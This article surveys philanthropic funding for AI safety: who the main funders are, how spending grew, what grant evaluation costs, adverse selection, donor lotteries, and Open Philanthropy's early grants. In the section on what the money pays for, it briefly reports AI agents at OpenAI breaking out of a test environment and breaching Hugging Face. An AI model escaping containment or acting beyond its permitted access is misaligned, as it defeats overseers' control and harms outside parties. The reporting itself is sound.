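# Effective altruism funding for AI safety: how large grantmakers choose, what evaluation costs, and which projects go unfunded

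## Who pays for AI safety work, and how funders decide

AI safety is work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts in ways its makers didn't intend. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work. Donations pay for much of the rest, and most of them have come from a few funders with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how money or a career can do the most good. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

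These funders all leave some worthwhile projects unfunded. A project may fall short of the funder's standard, conflict with a donor's preferences, or pose legal or reputational problems, or nobody may have had time to read the proposal carefully. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason applied. The reason matters because hiring more grantmakers would ease a shortage of time but wouldn't change a donor's preferences.

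### What the money pays for

Technical AI safety work develops ways to test AI systems and keep them under control. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites examples including Cybench, a set of hacking tests that evaluators run on new models before release, and the work of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that designs safety measures meant to work even when a model tries to get around them. Policy work includes studies at the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security on how to build enforcement into AI chips and how to protect a trained model from theft. Field-building includes training, such as the MATS research programme, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact's online courses, which more than 4,500 people had taken by late 2025.

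Some AI safety work has no paying customer. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes data on computing power and trends in AI models. Governments and newspapers cite this data, but companies have little commercial reason to produce it. Other work would be worth less if the company being examined paid for it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood, which relies on philanthropic money, including a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends the arrangement by arguing that governments move too slowly to build such safeguards in time, and he said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily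 want them regulating themselves".

That argument covers only part of the field. Companies have their own reasons to make their products behave safely, and they employ safety researchers for this. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from an online funding platform, also lists a fund of more than £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute, backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. It reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power that Nvidia values at $250 million over five years. Philanthropic totals therefore understate what the world spends on AI safety, perhaps by a lot.

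### Choosing a cause

Effective altruists usually compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good would come of solving the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort it already attracts, and tractability is how far extra effort would get. With suitable units the three multiply into one quantity:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

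The last factor is neglectedness. A million dollars adds 10% to a field with a budget of $10 million but only 0.1% to a field with $1 billion, so if the other two factors are equal, a dollar does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. The algebra is exact, but for AI risk the first two factors are mostly matters of judgement. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls doubting for years that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, and says that fast progress in AI has since shifted his view.

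In 2018 the careers charity 80,000 Hours applied a version of this test and ranked AI as a more pressing problem than global health. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, calls the finding counterintuitive and connects it with a long-standing complaint that the movement's preference for numbers leads it to put a hypothetical disaster ahead of existing suffering that people know how to relieve. The complaint has some force against the ranking but less against the spending of that period. By the estimates in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), AI received about 10% of the movement's money in 2019 and global health 44%, partly because many donors to global health would not have given to anything else.

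### Choosing a grant

Funders can use the test to choose which field to enter, but it is of little use for deciding which of two laboratories to support. Grantmakers (the people who find, examine and recommend grants) use different terms for that decision.

A *funding bar* is the lowest expected good per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. If a funder can spend its whole budget on grants that each do ten units of good per dollar, it will refuse one that does eight. Coefficient Giving says it applies this idea to its budgets, trying to make the last dollar do about as much good in one fund as in another and moving money when it does not. AI safety has no agreed unit of good, so the bar there is largely a grantmaker's sense of how a proposal compares with the weakest grants already made.

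*Counterfactual impact* is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave its first $250,000 for the programme that became MATS, which students were then running as a side project. The grant's counterfactual impact was large if the students would otherwise have dropped the programme, and small if another donor would have funded it.

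*Room for more funding* is how much more money an organisation could use well now. Open Philanthropy examined this for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and found that the institute could use £1 million to raise its reserves from about £327,000 and the rest to hire junior staff.

In *passive grantmaking*, a funder judges the proposals that arrive, as BlueDot does with its rapid grants, whose application form takes about fifteen minutes. In *active grantmaking*, the funder starts from a gap and finds or creates a team to fill it, for example by deciding that an institute should exist and looking for someone to lead it. Berger writes that many of Coefficient's best grants were active. Staff had to recruit a founder before there was anything to fund, but the eventual grant was far above the funding bar. By his account, such grants also take far more labour per dollar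 at the start. So a project that would easily clear the bar can be missing from a funder's list because nobody has yet done the work to create it.

### How spending has grown

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is the earliest careful count of AI safety spending. It estimates $1.75 million in 2014, when nearly all the work took place at two institutes, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. (Some later summaries give about $9 million for 2017.) The count covers the budgets of groups working explicitly on the risk from superintelligent machines, including safety researchers inside companies at an assumed cost of $300,000 each. It leaves out near-term policy and tries to assign money to the year the work happened, which may be well after a donor announced the grant.

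The usual figure for 2019 is about $40 million, from 80,000 Hours, which used a quite different method from the 2017 estimate. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, because that funder often paid for three or more years at once, and added a guess for other donors in the effective altruism movement. It left out company teams. Part of the apparent fourfold rise in two years therefore comes from the change in method, since some of the grants behind the 2019 figure were made in 2017 and paid for later work.

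No single series covers the years since. Open Philanthropy's public database showed about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. In the same year the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays for, gave $33 million across all its causes, on Manifund's figures. For 2024 the published numbers differ by a factor of ten or more:

- $46 million is what Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety research alone.
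- $168 million is what it committed to technical safety, security and field-building together, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post of September 2026.
- Roughly $450 million to $750 million is the implied total for all philanthropy. Coefficient Giving estimated that donors gave about twenty times as much to climate work, which received $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023.

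Estimates for 2025 also differ. Coefficient's technical grants came to $157 million, and its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building came to $351 million. Manifund credits Coefficient with $409 million by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more generally. Manifund's list of funders adds up to about $566 million for the year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from a baseline of $220 million for the entire field, which is less than Coefficient alone says it committed. That figure covers only what Chuzeville calls strict AI safety and is one analyst's input to a model of future giving, so it is better read as reflecting a narrow definition than as a competing measurement.

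For 2026, Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, and Manifund's whole list adds up to about $1.85 billion. That total is more than organisations will spend in the year, because some of the money covers several years, such as Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch over three, and some is counted twice when one funder on the list gives to another. Manifund also keeps a database of past grants, Trace, which recorded about $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in November 2026. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the database's cause labels and that the totals for funders that do not report them are guesses.

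Coefficient's own figures are the safest evidence of growth because they are the only series whose scope stays fixed. They rose from $168 million to $351 million and then to more than $1 billion, about a sixfold increase in two years. They overstate the field's growth if other donors grew more slowly, though several of those donors say they are also expanding fast. Either way, the field is less neglected than it was. An extra million dollars would have raised its budget by nearly a tenth in 2017 but adds only about 0.05% in 2026, so the case for another gift now depends much more on what that particular gift would do.

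### The main funders in 2026

The figures in this table come from Manifund's bulletin as of 1 November 2026. "Est." marks Manifund's estimates and extrapolations, and "target" marks an amount a funder has said it aims for. The average grant size is the amount of money divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Usual grant size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
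| Coefficient Giving | $409m (public grants only) | $1bn (target) | 75 (est.) | $12,000 to $160m |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250m (est.) | 3 (publicly named) | Not published |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60m | $200m (target, since removed from its site) | 18 (est.) | Not published |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30m | Up to $100m (target, all causes) | 11 (est.) | $100,000 to $15m |
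| Astralis Foundation (UK pooled fund) | No annual figure | $100m (target) | 12 | Not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m (all causes) | $64m (all causes) | 10 | About $550,000 on average |
| Lightcone Commons (pooled funding rounds, new in 2026) | $0 | $45m (its own forecast) | 2 (est.) | Not published |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (fast grants from several donors) | $15m (est.) | $40m (est.) | 1 (est.) | About $100,000 on average, for the few it lists publicly |
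| Schmidt Sciences (foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10m | $20m (est.) | 2 (est.) | About $370,000 on average |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost nothing | $11m (est.) | 1 (est.) | $100 to $200,000 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (German, founded by an investor) | No figure | $10m (est.) | 2 (est.) | Not published |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m (est.) | 2 (est.) | Up to $500,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m (est.) | 1 | $10,000 to $150,000 |

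Although SFF is labeled an all-causes funder, about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

A new group that is unknown to these funders' staff can compete for only a small part of the money. Manifund marks six of the thirteen funders as open to general applications (SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund), and together they account for about $142 million, or less than 8%, of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient also runs open calls on stated subjects, chiefly training and field-building, so the share open to applicants is higher. But Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not answer most of those it receives.

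### One donor's share

*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* (Todd, December 2024) estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. Todd knew the field well and had just served as a judge in an SFF round, but his figure is an informed, unaudited estimate. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy conceded that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of the funding.

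Later figures broadly support his view for 2025. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the money on Manifund's list that year. But donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed across all its causes. Good Ventures' share of AI safety money would fall below half only if around $126 million of that outside money went to AI safety. That is possible, but it would mean that outside donors gave a much larger share of their money to AI than Coefficient did overall.

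In 2026, Coefficient's share of the list falls to about 54% as the OpenAI Foundation and others join. Moskovitz also gives through other channels, including $29 million in SFF's main round and about $5 million in the first round of Lightcone Commons. The fortune behind Good Ventures provides about 45% of the total if outside donors again supply a fifth of Coefficient's money, and about 56% if they supply none. The claim that this fortune provides "more than half" may therefore no longer be true, and is best quoted with its date.

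Because so much of the money comes from Good Ventures, a group it will not support has to compete for whatever the other donors have. Todd estimated that such groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round he judged. The largest funder's mistakes also affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and says it was glad that the much smaller Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work. The capacity to judge proposals is about as concentrated as the money. Of the roughly 140 full-time staff that Manifund counts across the thirteen funders, 75 work at Coefficient. Across all thirteen, there is about $13 million to place in 2026 for each full-time staff member, though SFF and Lightcone Commons also use part-time judges.

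## What it costs to evaluate a grant

Evaluating a grant takes staff time, advice from outside experts, and weeks or months of delay. The largest loss is often the other grants that the same people could have made in that time, and this loss doesn't appear in any budget.

### From first call to renewal

At Coefficient Giving, most grants begin when an investigator finds a promising person or organisation and arranges a call. If the call goes well, the investigator writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether the idea deserves a full investigation. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes this early check as a way to save everyone's time, including the applicant's. Staff sometimes skip it for proposals from an open call and for renewals of about the same size.

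A full investigation usually takes one to three months, or four to six for a complex or multi-year grant. The investigator asks what the applicant plans to do, why it would matter, what might go wrong, and how the applicant would use different amounts of money. Levine (2019), in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, adds questions about the quality of the leadership and how the project fits with others in its field, and asks investigators to predict how the grant will turn out. Investigators also consult outsiders. A manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism's own organisations, guessed that the fund got opinions from an average of three outside people on each grant it approved, though sometimes from none and often from more than five.

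Applicants also spend time on the evaluation. Coefficient now expects an investigation to take about 20 hours of an applicant's time, whereas Open Philanthropy used to estimate 2 to 10. Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some teams could pay applicants who had spent a lot of time and received no grant. The payment could be up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours, plus up to $250 for each further hour, so an applicant who had spent 20 hours might get $5,000.

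The investigator then writes up the case for senior staff, who usually decide within one or two weeks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Projects, People and Processes*, the person who decides generally knows much less than the investigator, who knows much less than the applicant. Much of an investigator's work is therefore explaining things to people who lack the time to look for themselves. Certain senior staff can avoid most of this by making "discretionary" grants, which have a much shorter approval process. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* put the limit for these at 10% of a programme officer's grantmaking. Some smaller funds vote instead. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, according to *Our grantmaking process*, one manager studies an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and the other managers can then add their own scores.

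After approval, Coefficient Giving's grants team works out a legal structure, checks the recipient, and sends a formal recommendation to the organisation that will pay, such as Good Ventures. More than 99.5% of approved grants go through. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for US nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad. From the start of a typical investigation, a US nonprofit waits about two to four months for payment.

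After a grant is paid, Coefficient Giving's investigators usually speak to the recipient about every six months, and what they learn strongly influences whether they renew the grant. A renewal needs a new investigation, though sometimes a quicker one. In the discussion under a Coefficient recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the post's author explained that staff didn't have the capacity to reassess every recipient's room for more funding every few months. An organisation that Coefficient already likes may therefore go short of money because nobody has checked whether it needs more.

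Coefficient doesn't publish how many staff hours a grant takes, and other funders' figures come from memory rather than timesheets. The EA Infrastructure Fund manager believed that the fund spent about one hour per $10,000 granted. He had not checked the figure but trusted it to within a factor of ten. In 2019 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants, estimated that evaluating an unknown applicant with a demanding plan required at least 5 extra hours of interviews, reference checks and analysis, and often 10. Without this work, he expected the average grant of this kind to do more harm than good. He calculated that it would have added 250 to 500 hours to a round of about 100 applications, in which the fund granted nearly $1 million. That is one extra hour for every $2,000 to $4,000 granted.

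Coefficient told applicants in a recruitment post that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. In a 2,000-hour working year, that would be more than $15,000 an hour.

### What an hour of evaluation yields

A simple model shows why grant size matters so much. Suppose that a grant of G dollars takes h hours to evaluate and does v units of good per dollar, while the money's next-best use would do v₀ units per dollar. The gain from making the grant is G(v − v₀), so:

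good per hour = G(v − v₀) / h

Suppose a $50,000 grant takes 20 hours to evaluate and a $5 million grant takes 100. The funder allocates $2,500 per hour of evaluation on the small grant and $50,000 per hour on the large one. If the funder is short of time, the small grant has to offer 20 times as much surplus good per dollar (v − v₀) for an hour spent evaluating it to be equally worthwhile.

Salaries don't explain this gap. At $100 an hour, evaluating the small grant costs $2,000, or 4% of the grant, and evaluating the large one costs $10,000, or 0.2%. A funder that could hire as many good evaluators as it wanted at that wage would pay for both evaluations. But when good evaluators are hard to find, each hour they spend on a grant also means giving up whatever they could have achieved by working on something else.

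When money is the scarce resource instead, the ranking can reverse. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in its next-best use, 3 in the small grant, and 1.5 in the large grant.

| | Small grant | Large grant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Evaluation time | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| Good per dollar | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total surplus | 100,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Surplus per hour | 5,000 | 25,000 |
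| Surplus per dollar | 2 | 0.5 |

A funder with too few evaluators should choose the large grant, which yields five times as much surplus per hour of evaluation. If the funder has plenty of evaluators but too little money, it should choose the small grant, which yields four times as much surplus per dollar. Counting the evaluators' wages hardly affects this second choice, because the small grant would still be the better one if it did only 4% more good per dollar than the large one.

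Most funders are short of both. They can allow for this by putting a price on time. If an hour would otherwise yield p units of good, a grant is worth evaluating only when

v > v₀ + p × h/G

The last term raises the funding bar by an amount that grows with the hours needed per dollar granted. If an hour is worth 25,000 units, as it is on the large grant in the table, the bar is 1.5 units per dollar for that grant and 11 for the small one. The small grant could therefore do ten times as much good as the money's next-best use and still not be worth the funder's time.

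The problem is smaller than the model implies if funders can spend less time on small grants. At the Infrastructure Fund's rate of one hour per $10,000, the $50,000 grant takes 5 hours and moves $10,000 an hour, so it needs only 5 times the surplus of the large grant. But h should also include the hours spent on proposals the funder rejects. If one investigation in four leads to a grant, and each takes equally long, the yield per hour falls to a quarter.

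Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, uses similar arithmetic to argue that grantmakers should spend most of their time looking for exceptional projects. Moving $1 million from its next-best use to a project ten times as good creates a surplus worth $9 million, while moving it to a project 1.5 times as good creates one worth $500,000. The first surplus is 18 times as large, so a grantmaker could spend 18 times as long finding that project and still create the same surplus per hour. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical team, likewise writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the job isn't mainly about deciding marginal cases.

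### Which projects cost the most to judge

Small projects are at a disadvantage because parts of an evaluation, such as the first call and the legal checks, take about as long for a small grant as for a large one. New organisations face this problem too, because they usually ask for little money, and they also have no track record for an investigator to examine.

For new organisations, though, the formula may leave out much of the benefit. For example, Open Philanthropy's first grant for what became MATS also gave funders the chance to support a much larger programme later. Evaluators will undervalue projects like this if they count only what the first grant achieves, but since most small projects stay small, they will overvalue them if they count every possible future success.

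Grantmakers need an extra 5 to 10 hours of interviews and reference checks to evaluate applicants they don't know, but may not need them for someone they have worked with. Even a fair grantmaker who is short of time will therefore tend to fund familiar people, and a good project can go unfunded just because its founder lives in a city where the grantmaker has few contacts.

Evaluating a technical proposal may require an expert whom the funder doesn't employ. If that expert is also one of the few people able to do the research, advising the funder takes time away from it. Funders can rely instead on the applicant's reputation and references, which are quicker to check, but this favours people whom others already know.

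### Adverse selection and harmful grants

One reason funders don't save time by checking proposals less is adverse selection. The proposals that reach a funder tend to be ones that better-informed funders have already refused. If half of all proposals are good, and the first funder to see them accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, only 20% of the proposals it refuses are good. A second funder who doesn't know about the refusals will greatly overestimate the share that are good.

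The effect is weaker when the first funder is short of time. If it reads only half of the proposals and refuses the rest unread, 40% of the refused proposals are good. Both figures come from invented numbers, but in general, the more often funders refuse for lack of time, the weaker a refusal is as evidence about a project's quality.

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) gives anonymised cases, most from the Long-Term Future Fund. An academic applied for money to pursue research that the application described as new. None of the fund's managers knew the field, so Linch consulted a respected scientist in a neighbouring one, who said the idea was already common there. Another application had endorsements and plenty of fashionable terms, but after much discussion the managers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research to make AI more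 capable. In other cases, a previous grant had produced no results and no explanation, or Linch found credible evidence of serious misconduct.

Many of these projects later found money elsewhere. Several donors told one of Linch's colleagues that they had funded projects because they felt sure the Long-Term Future Fund would approve them and because they could pay sooner than the fund could. The fund had already rejected some of those projects.

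Linch's examples don't show how common such problems are, because Linch chose them partly for the risks they involved. Linch says that funders mostly reject projects because the expected results don't justify the expense. In one case, Linch had begun to look into some warning signs in an applicant's history when another funder gave the applicant money, apparently without the same checks, and the problems Linch worried about didn't occur.

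A funder can reduce adverse selection with little effort by asking other funders what they know. By August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had done this fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection and the sensitivity of the information made it difficult for most applications. Austin Chen of Manifund thought consulting other funders was worthwhile only for grants above about $50,000, because each check interrupts someone and delays the applicant's money. Manifund had done so on 2 of its first 20 or so grants.

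Sharing opinions also makes funders less independent. If they all defer to the first refusal, a single mistake can keep a project from getting funded anywhere, and the applicant may never hear the reason. Linch would share expert opinions that the next funder couldn't easily get and concerns about an applicant's character, but not the mere fact that a proposal had fallen below the first funder's bar.

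Funders also check carefully because some grants could do harm. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to screen out work that could speed up AI progress, or that could encourage complacency by making dangerous AI look safe. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter on Linch's post, gave the example of paying for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing. He argued that a grant for work on catastrophic risks can leave the field worse off, whereas a startup investor can lose only the investment.

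Chen thought funders gave this argument too much weight. He imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do almost nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of net good, while a funder that tried to pick the best ten might miss the one that does 1,000. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything does 1,000 units of net harm, and careful screening becomes essential. Chen suspected that the first case was closer to the truth, and that the best projects often look unpromising at the start. Nobody has measured which case AI safety resembles, and the answer may differ between projects such as a mathematics paper and a campaign aimed at politicians.

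The possibility of harm also affects how long to spend on a single grant. Suppose that ten more hours of checking have a 10% chance of showing a $50,000 grant to be worthless. Those hours would save $5,000 on average, or $500 an hour. That is well above an evaluator's wage but far below the $15,000 an hour that Coefficient's recruits might move. If the bad project would also do $1 million of damage, the same ten hours would save $105,000 on average, or $10,500 an hour. These figures fit Stein-Perlman's advice that where evaluators are the bottleneck, a funder should sometimes pay after only a brief look, unless the project could do serious damage.

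### Donor lotteries

The smaller the donation, the harder it is to justify the time needed to evaluate a grant. Someone with $1,000 to give can hardly justify 20 hours of research, and the sum is too small to start an organisation or fund a new post. Shulman (2016) proposed a solution to both problems in *Donor lotteries*. In his example, Alice puts $1,000 into a larger donor's donor-advised fund, an account that holds donated money until the donor recommends grants. In return, she gets a 1-in-100 chance to decide where $100,000 goes.

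On average Alice still directs $1,000, but she has to do the research only if she wins. If she then spends twenty hours on it, she directs $5,000 for each hour of work, compared with $50 if she spent the same time researching her own $1,000 gift. *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022), though critical of lotteries, accepts that they can give donors the benefit of deeper research without requiring more of their time.

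Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano ran the first lottery in early 2017. Each $1,000 bought a 1% chance of winning. The draw used a random number that a US government agency was due to publish on a set date, so nobody could rig the result. The lotteries later grew, with a prize of $2 million in January 2023, according to an encyclopedia entry also called *Donor lotteries*.

A lottery suits donors who care about the expected result and don't mind a high chance of directing no money. The pot also has to be small enough that its last dollar does about as much good as its first. A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* questioned whether the movement as a whole gains, since a single winner might choose worse than many donors acting separately. A hundred donors know different people and projects, and the winner may lack that knowledge even after weeks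 of research. Lotteries also don't help the smallest projects much, because a winner with $100,000 has the same reason as any other busy grantmaker to make one large grant instead of twenty small ones.

### Is evaluation the bottleneck?

Effective altruists have disagreed about whether their movement is limited by its capacity to vet projects since at least 2019, when a forum post, *EA is vetting-constrained*, argued that it was. The post starts from three premises: effective altruists control billions of dollars, many talented people want to work for effective altruist organisations but can't get jobs, and at least 10 to 20 young organisations would use the money to employ them. Its author knew at least five founders of such organisations.

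The author offers two possible reasons why the money doesn't reach the organisations. Grantmakers might be holding to a high standard, perhaps to protect the movement's reputation. Or they might have too few staff to tell which newcomers meet the standard, and so refuse them or choose an established group to be safe. The author thinks both are probably true but stresses the second, citing two cases. In one, a funder said it lacked the expertise to judge a startup's project and relied more on references. In the other, a startup approached at least four funders, and three deferred to the fourth. That funder postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and at one point admitted it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

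In August 2018 the EA Funds, pooled funds for effective altruist donors, had paid only established organisations. The post's author found it hard to believe that every established organisation would do more good with an extra dollar than every new one, and concluded that funders should expand their capacity to evaluate and then support more organisations.

The third premise is the weakest. The fact that founders want money doesn't show that their projects deserve it, and two anecdotes can't show that most refusals came from a lack of time. The author also had a stake in the outcome, having first posted anonymously to avoid endangering projects that these funders might support. A commenter pointed out that the funds' next two rounds had included some less established groups.

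Grantmakers who replied accepted parts of the argument but located the shortage elsewhere:

- Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which paid for work to strengthen the effective altruism movement. Her fund had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent longer on each. It funded about a quarter of them, and about half clearly fell short. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and when she looked further she usually confirmed her first impression. She thought that her area lacked mentoring and active outreach.
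- Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought that funders had already made some of the easiest grants. The next ones took more work, because a team might be unknown or inexperienced, or might need help to sharpen a vague idea. She wanted more people who could act as both grantmakers and mentors, but suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world.
- Jan Kulveit of the Future of Humanity Institute considered the time of senior experts the tightest limit. More staff at the funders would help less than people expected, since those staff would still have to consult the same few busy experts. Another commenter doubted this, because venture capitalists often judge the founding team without being leading experts in its field.

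Melchin's reply is the only one that clearly contradicts the post, and it concerns a fund that was still receiving only about a dozen applications per round a year later. In the model's terms, she saw too few projects with a high v. Zabel and Kulveit gave reasons for a high h. They therefore agreed with the post that grantmaking took too much scarce labour, and disagreed mainly about which kind of labour was scarce.

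One commenter argued that the shortage of evaluators depends on how high funders set the bar for funding. A funder with no bar wouldn't need to check anything, while one with an extremely high bar wouldn't find enough projects however much it checked. He suspected that standards were too high, partly because funders worried too much about the movement's reputation, which hiring evaluators would do little to change.

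Later evidence partly supports both sides. When Coefficient's technical team tripled, its grants grew about as fast and, by Coefficient's account, their quality changed little, as one would expect from the 2019 post. But Coefficient's 2026 recruitment post also calls for much more staff time for strategy and active grantmaking, which is closer to what Melchin and Zabel thought was missing.

### How many grantmakers there are

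The usual estimate is that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. A grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving made this estimate in about 20 minutes in March 2026 and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. Others have since repeated the lower range as though it came from an actual count.

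Manifund's count of about 140 staff is much higher, but it dates from November 2026 and includes people who don't investigate grants, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast the profession grew during the year.

If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. The former Coefficient grantmaker guessed that about a third of the job was other work, such as advising grant recipients and hiring. If that is typical, a grantmaker has to direct $12,500 to $25,000 in each remaining hour. The $50,000 grant that takes 20 hours works out to $2,500 an hour, so it would need 5 to 10 times as much surplus per dollar as an average grant to be an equally good use of time. The same grantmaker regularly saw proposals that plausibly cleared the bar wait too long or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. This is first-hand evidence that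 a lack of evaluation time leaves good projects unfunded, but it comes from one person, who was urging readers to become grantmakers.

New recruits also take up the time of experienced staff. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) recalls that as the fund's chair she spent the most time on applications handled by its newest managers. Coefficient hires generalist grantmakers straight from university, and some have moved large sums within 18 months, but it can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them.

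## Open Philanthropy's first decade of AI grants, 2015 to 2024

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends well-tested programmes such as malaria prevention. Holden Karnofsky co-founded both organisations and led Open Philanthropy until 2023, sharing the role with Alexander Berger for the last two years. Open Philanthropy began working on AI risk in 2015, when few other donors were interested. In an early review of the field, it noted that Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers.

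Open Philanthropy was concerned with transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that the cause would be a larger "bet" that year than the organisation's other focus areas, though not necessarily in money.

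Open Philanthropy did not know which policies would help. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI policy programme, wrote in 2020 that stricter rules in the US and Europe might reduce the danger, or might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the organisation paid for academic research, new institutions and training because of this uncertainty. It gave recipients a lot of freedom and funded people who disagreed about what the risks were.

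### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky explained the reasoning behind such grants in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He compared two hypothetical $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He would rate them equally because both prevent 500 deaths on average. *Hits-based giving* means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, and Karnofsky was willing to support projects that were more than 90% likely to fail.

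He expected the best philanthropy to look like this, partly because donors don't need to make a profit or persuade a wide public. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He conceded that the list might suffer from survivorship bias, since it leaves out donors whose gambles failed.

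Under this policy, Karnofsky preferred to leave decisions to the one person who knew a field best, because a compromise among many people would rarely produce an exceptional grant. He did not want staff to require strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, avoid controversy, or reject a grant because it would be hard to justify in public. Staff were to imagine the best and worst plausible results of each project, and to use the worst case to decide how much caution it needed.

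Karnofsky also accepted conflicts of interest that many foundations would try to avoid. Open Philanthropy hired people with strong connections in their fields, who were often friends with potential grantees. He feared that excluding friends' advice and proposals would mean missing some of the best ideas. His safeguards were to tell decision-makers about any connections, look for the best counterarguments, and consult staff without such ties.

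Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a funder is doing this well. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, there is about a 35% chance that ten grants will all fail, and a funder must make 44 grants to bring the chance of total failure below 1%. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing about the funder's judgement from a single failure. The policy also relies on trusted staff with deep knowledge of a field. Staff need years to acquire this knowledge, and they know the most about people they already know.

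### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a wider partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

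Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) justifies the grant mainly by the partnership with OpenAI. Staff thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations outside universities and government that best combined leading AI research, top researchers and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on safety. A close relationship would also help Open Philanthropy understand the field and react to developments it couldn't predict. Because OpenAI had other large donors, the grant wouldn't make it dependent on one funder.

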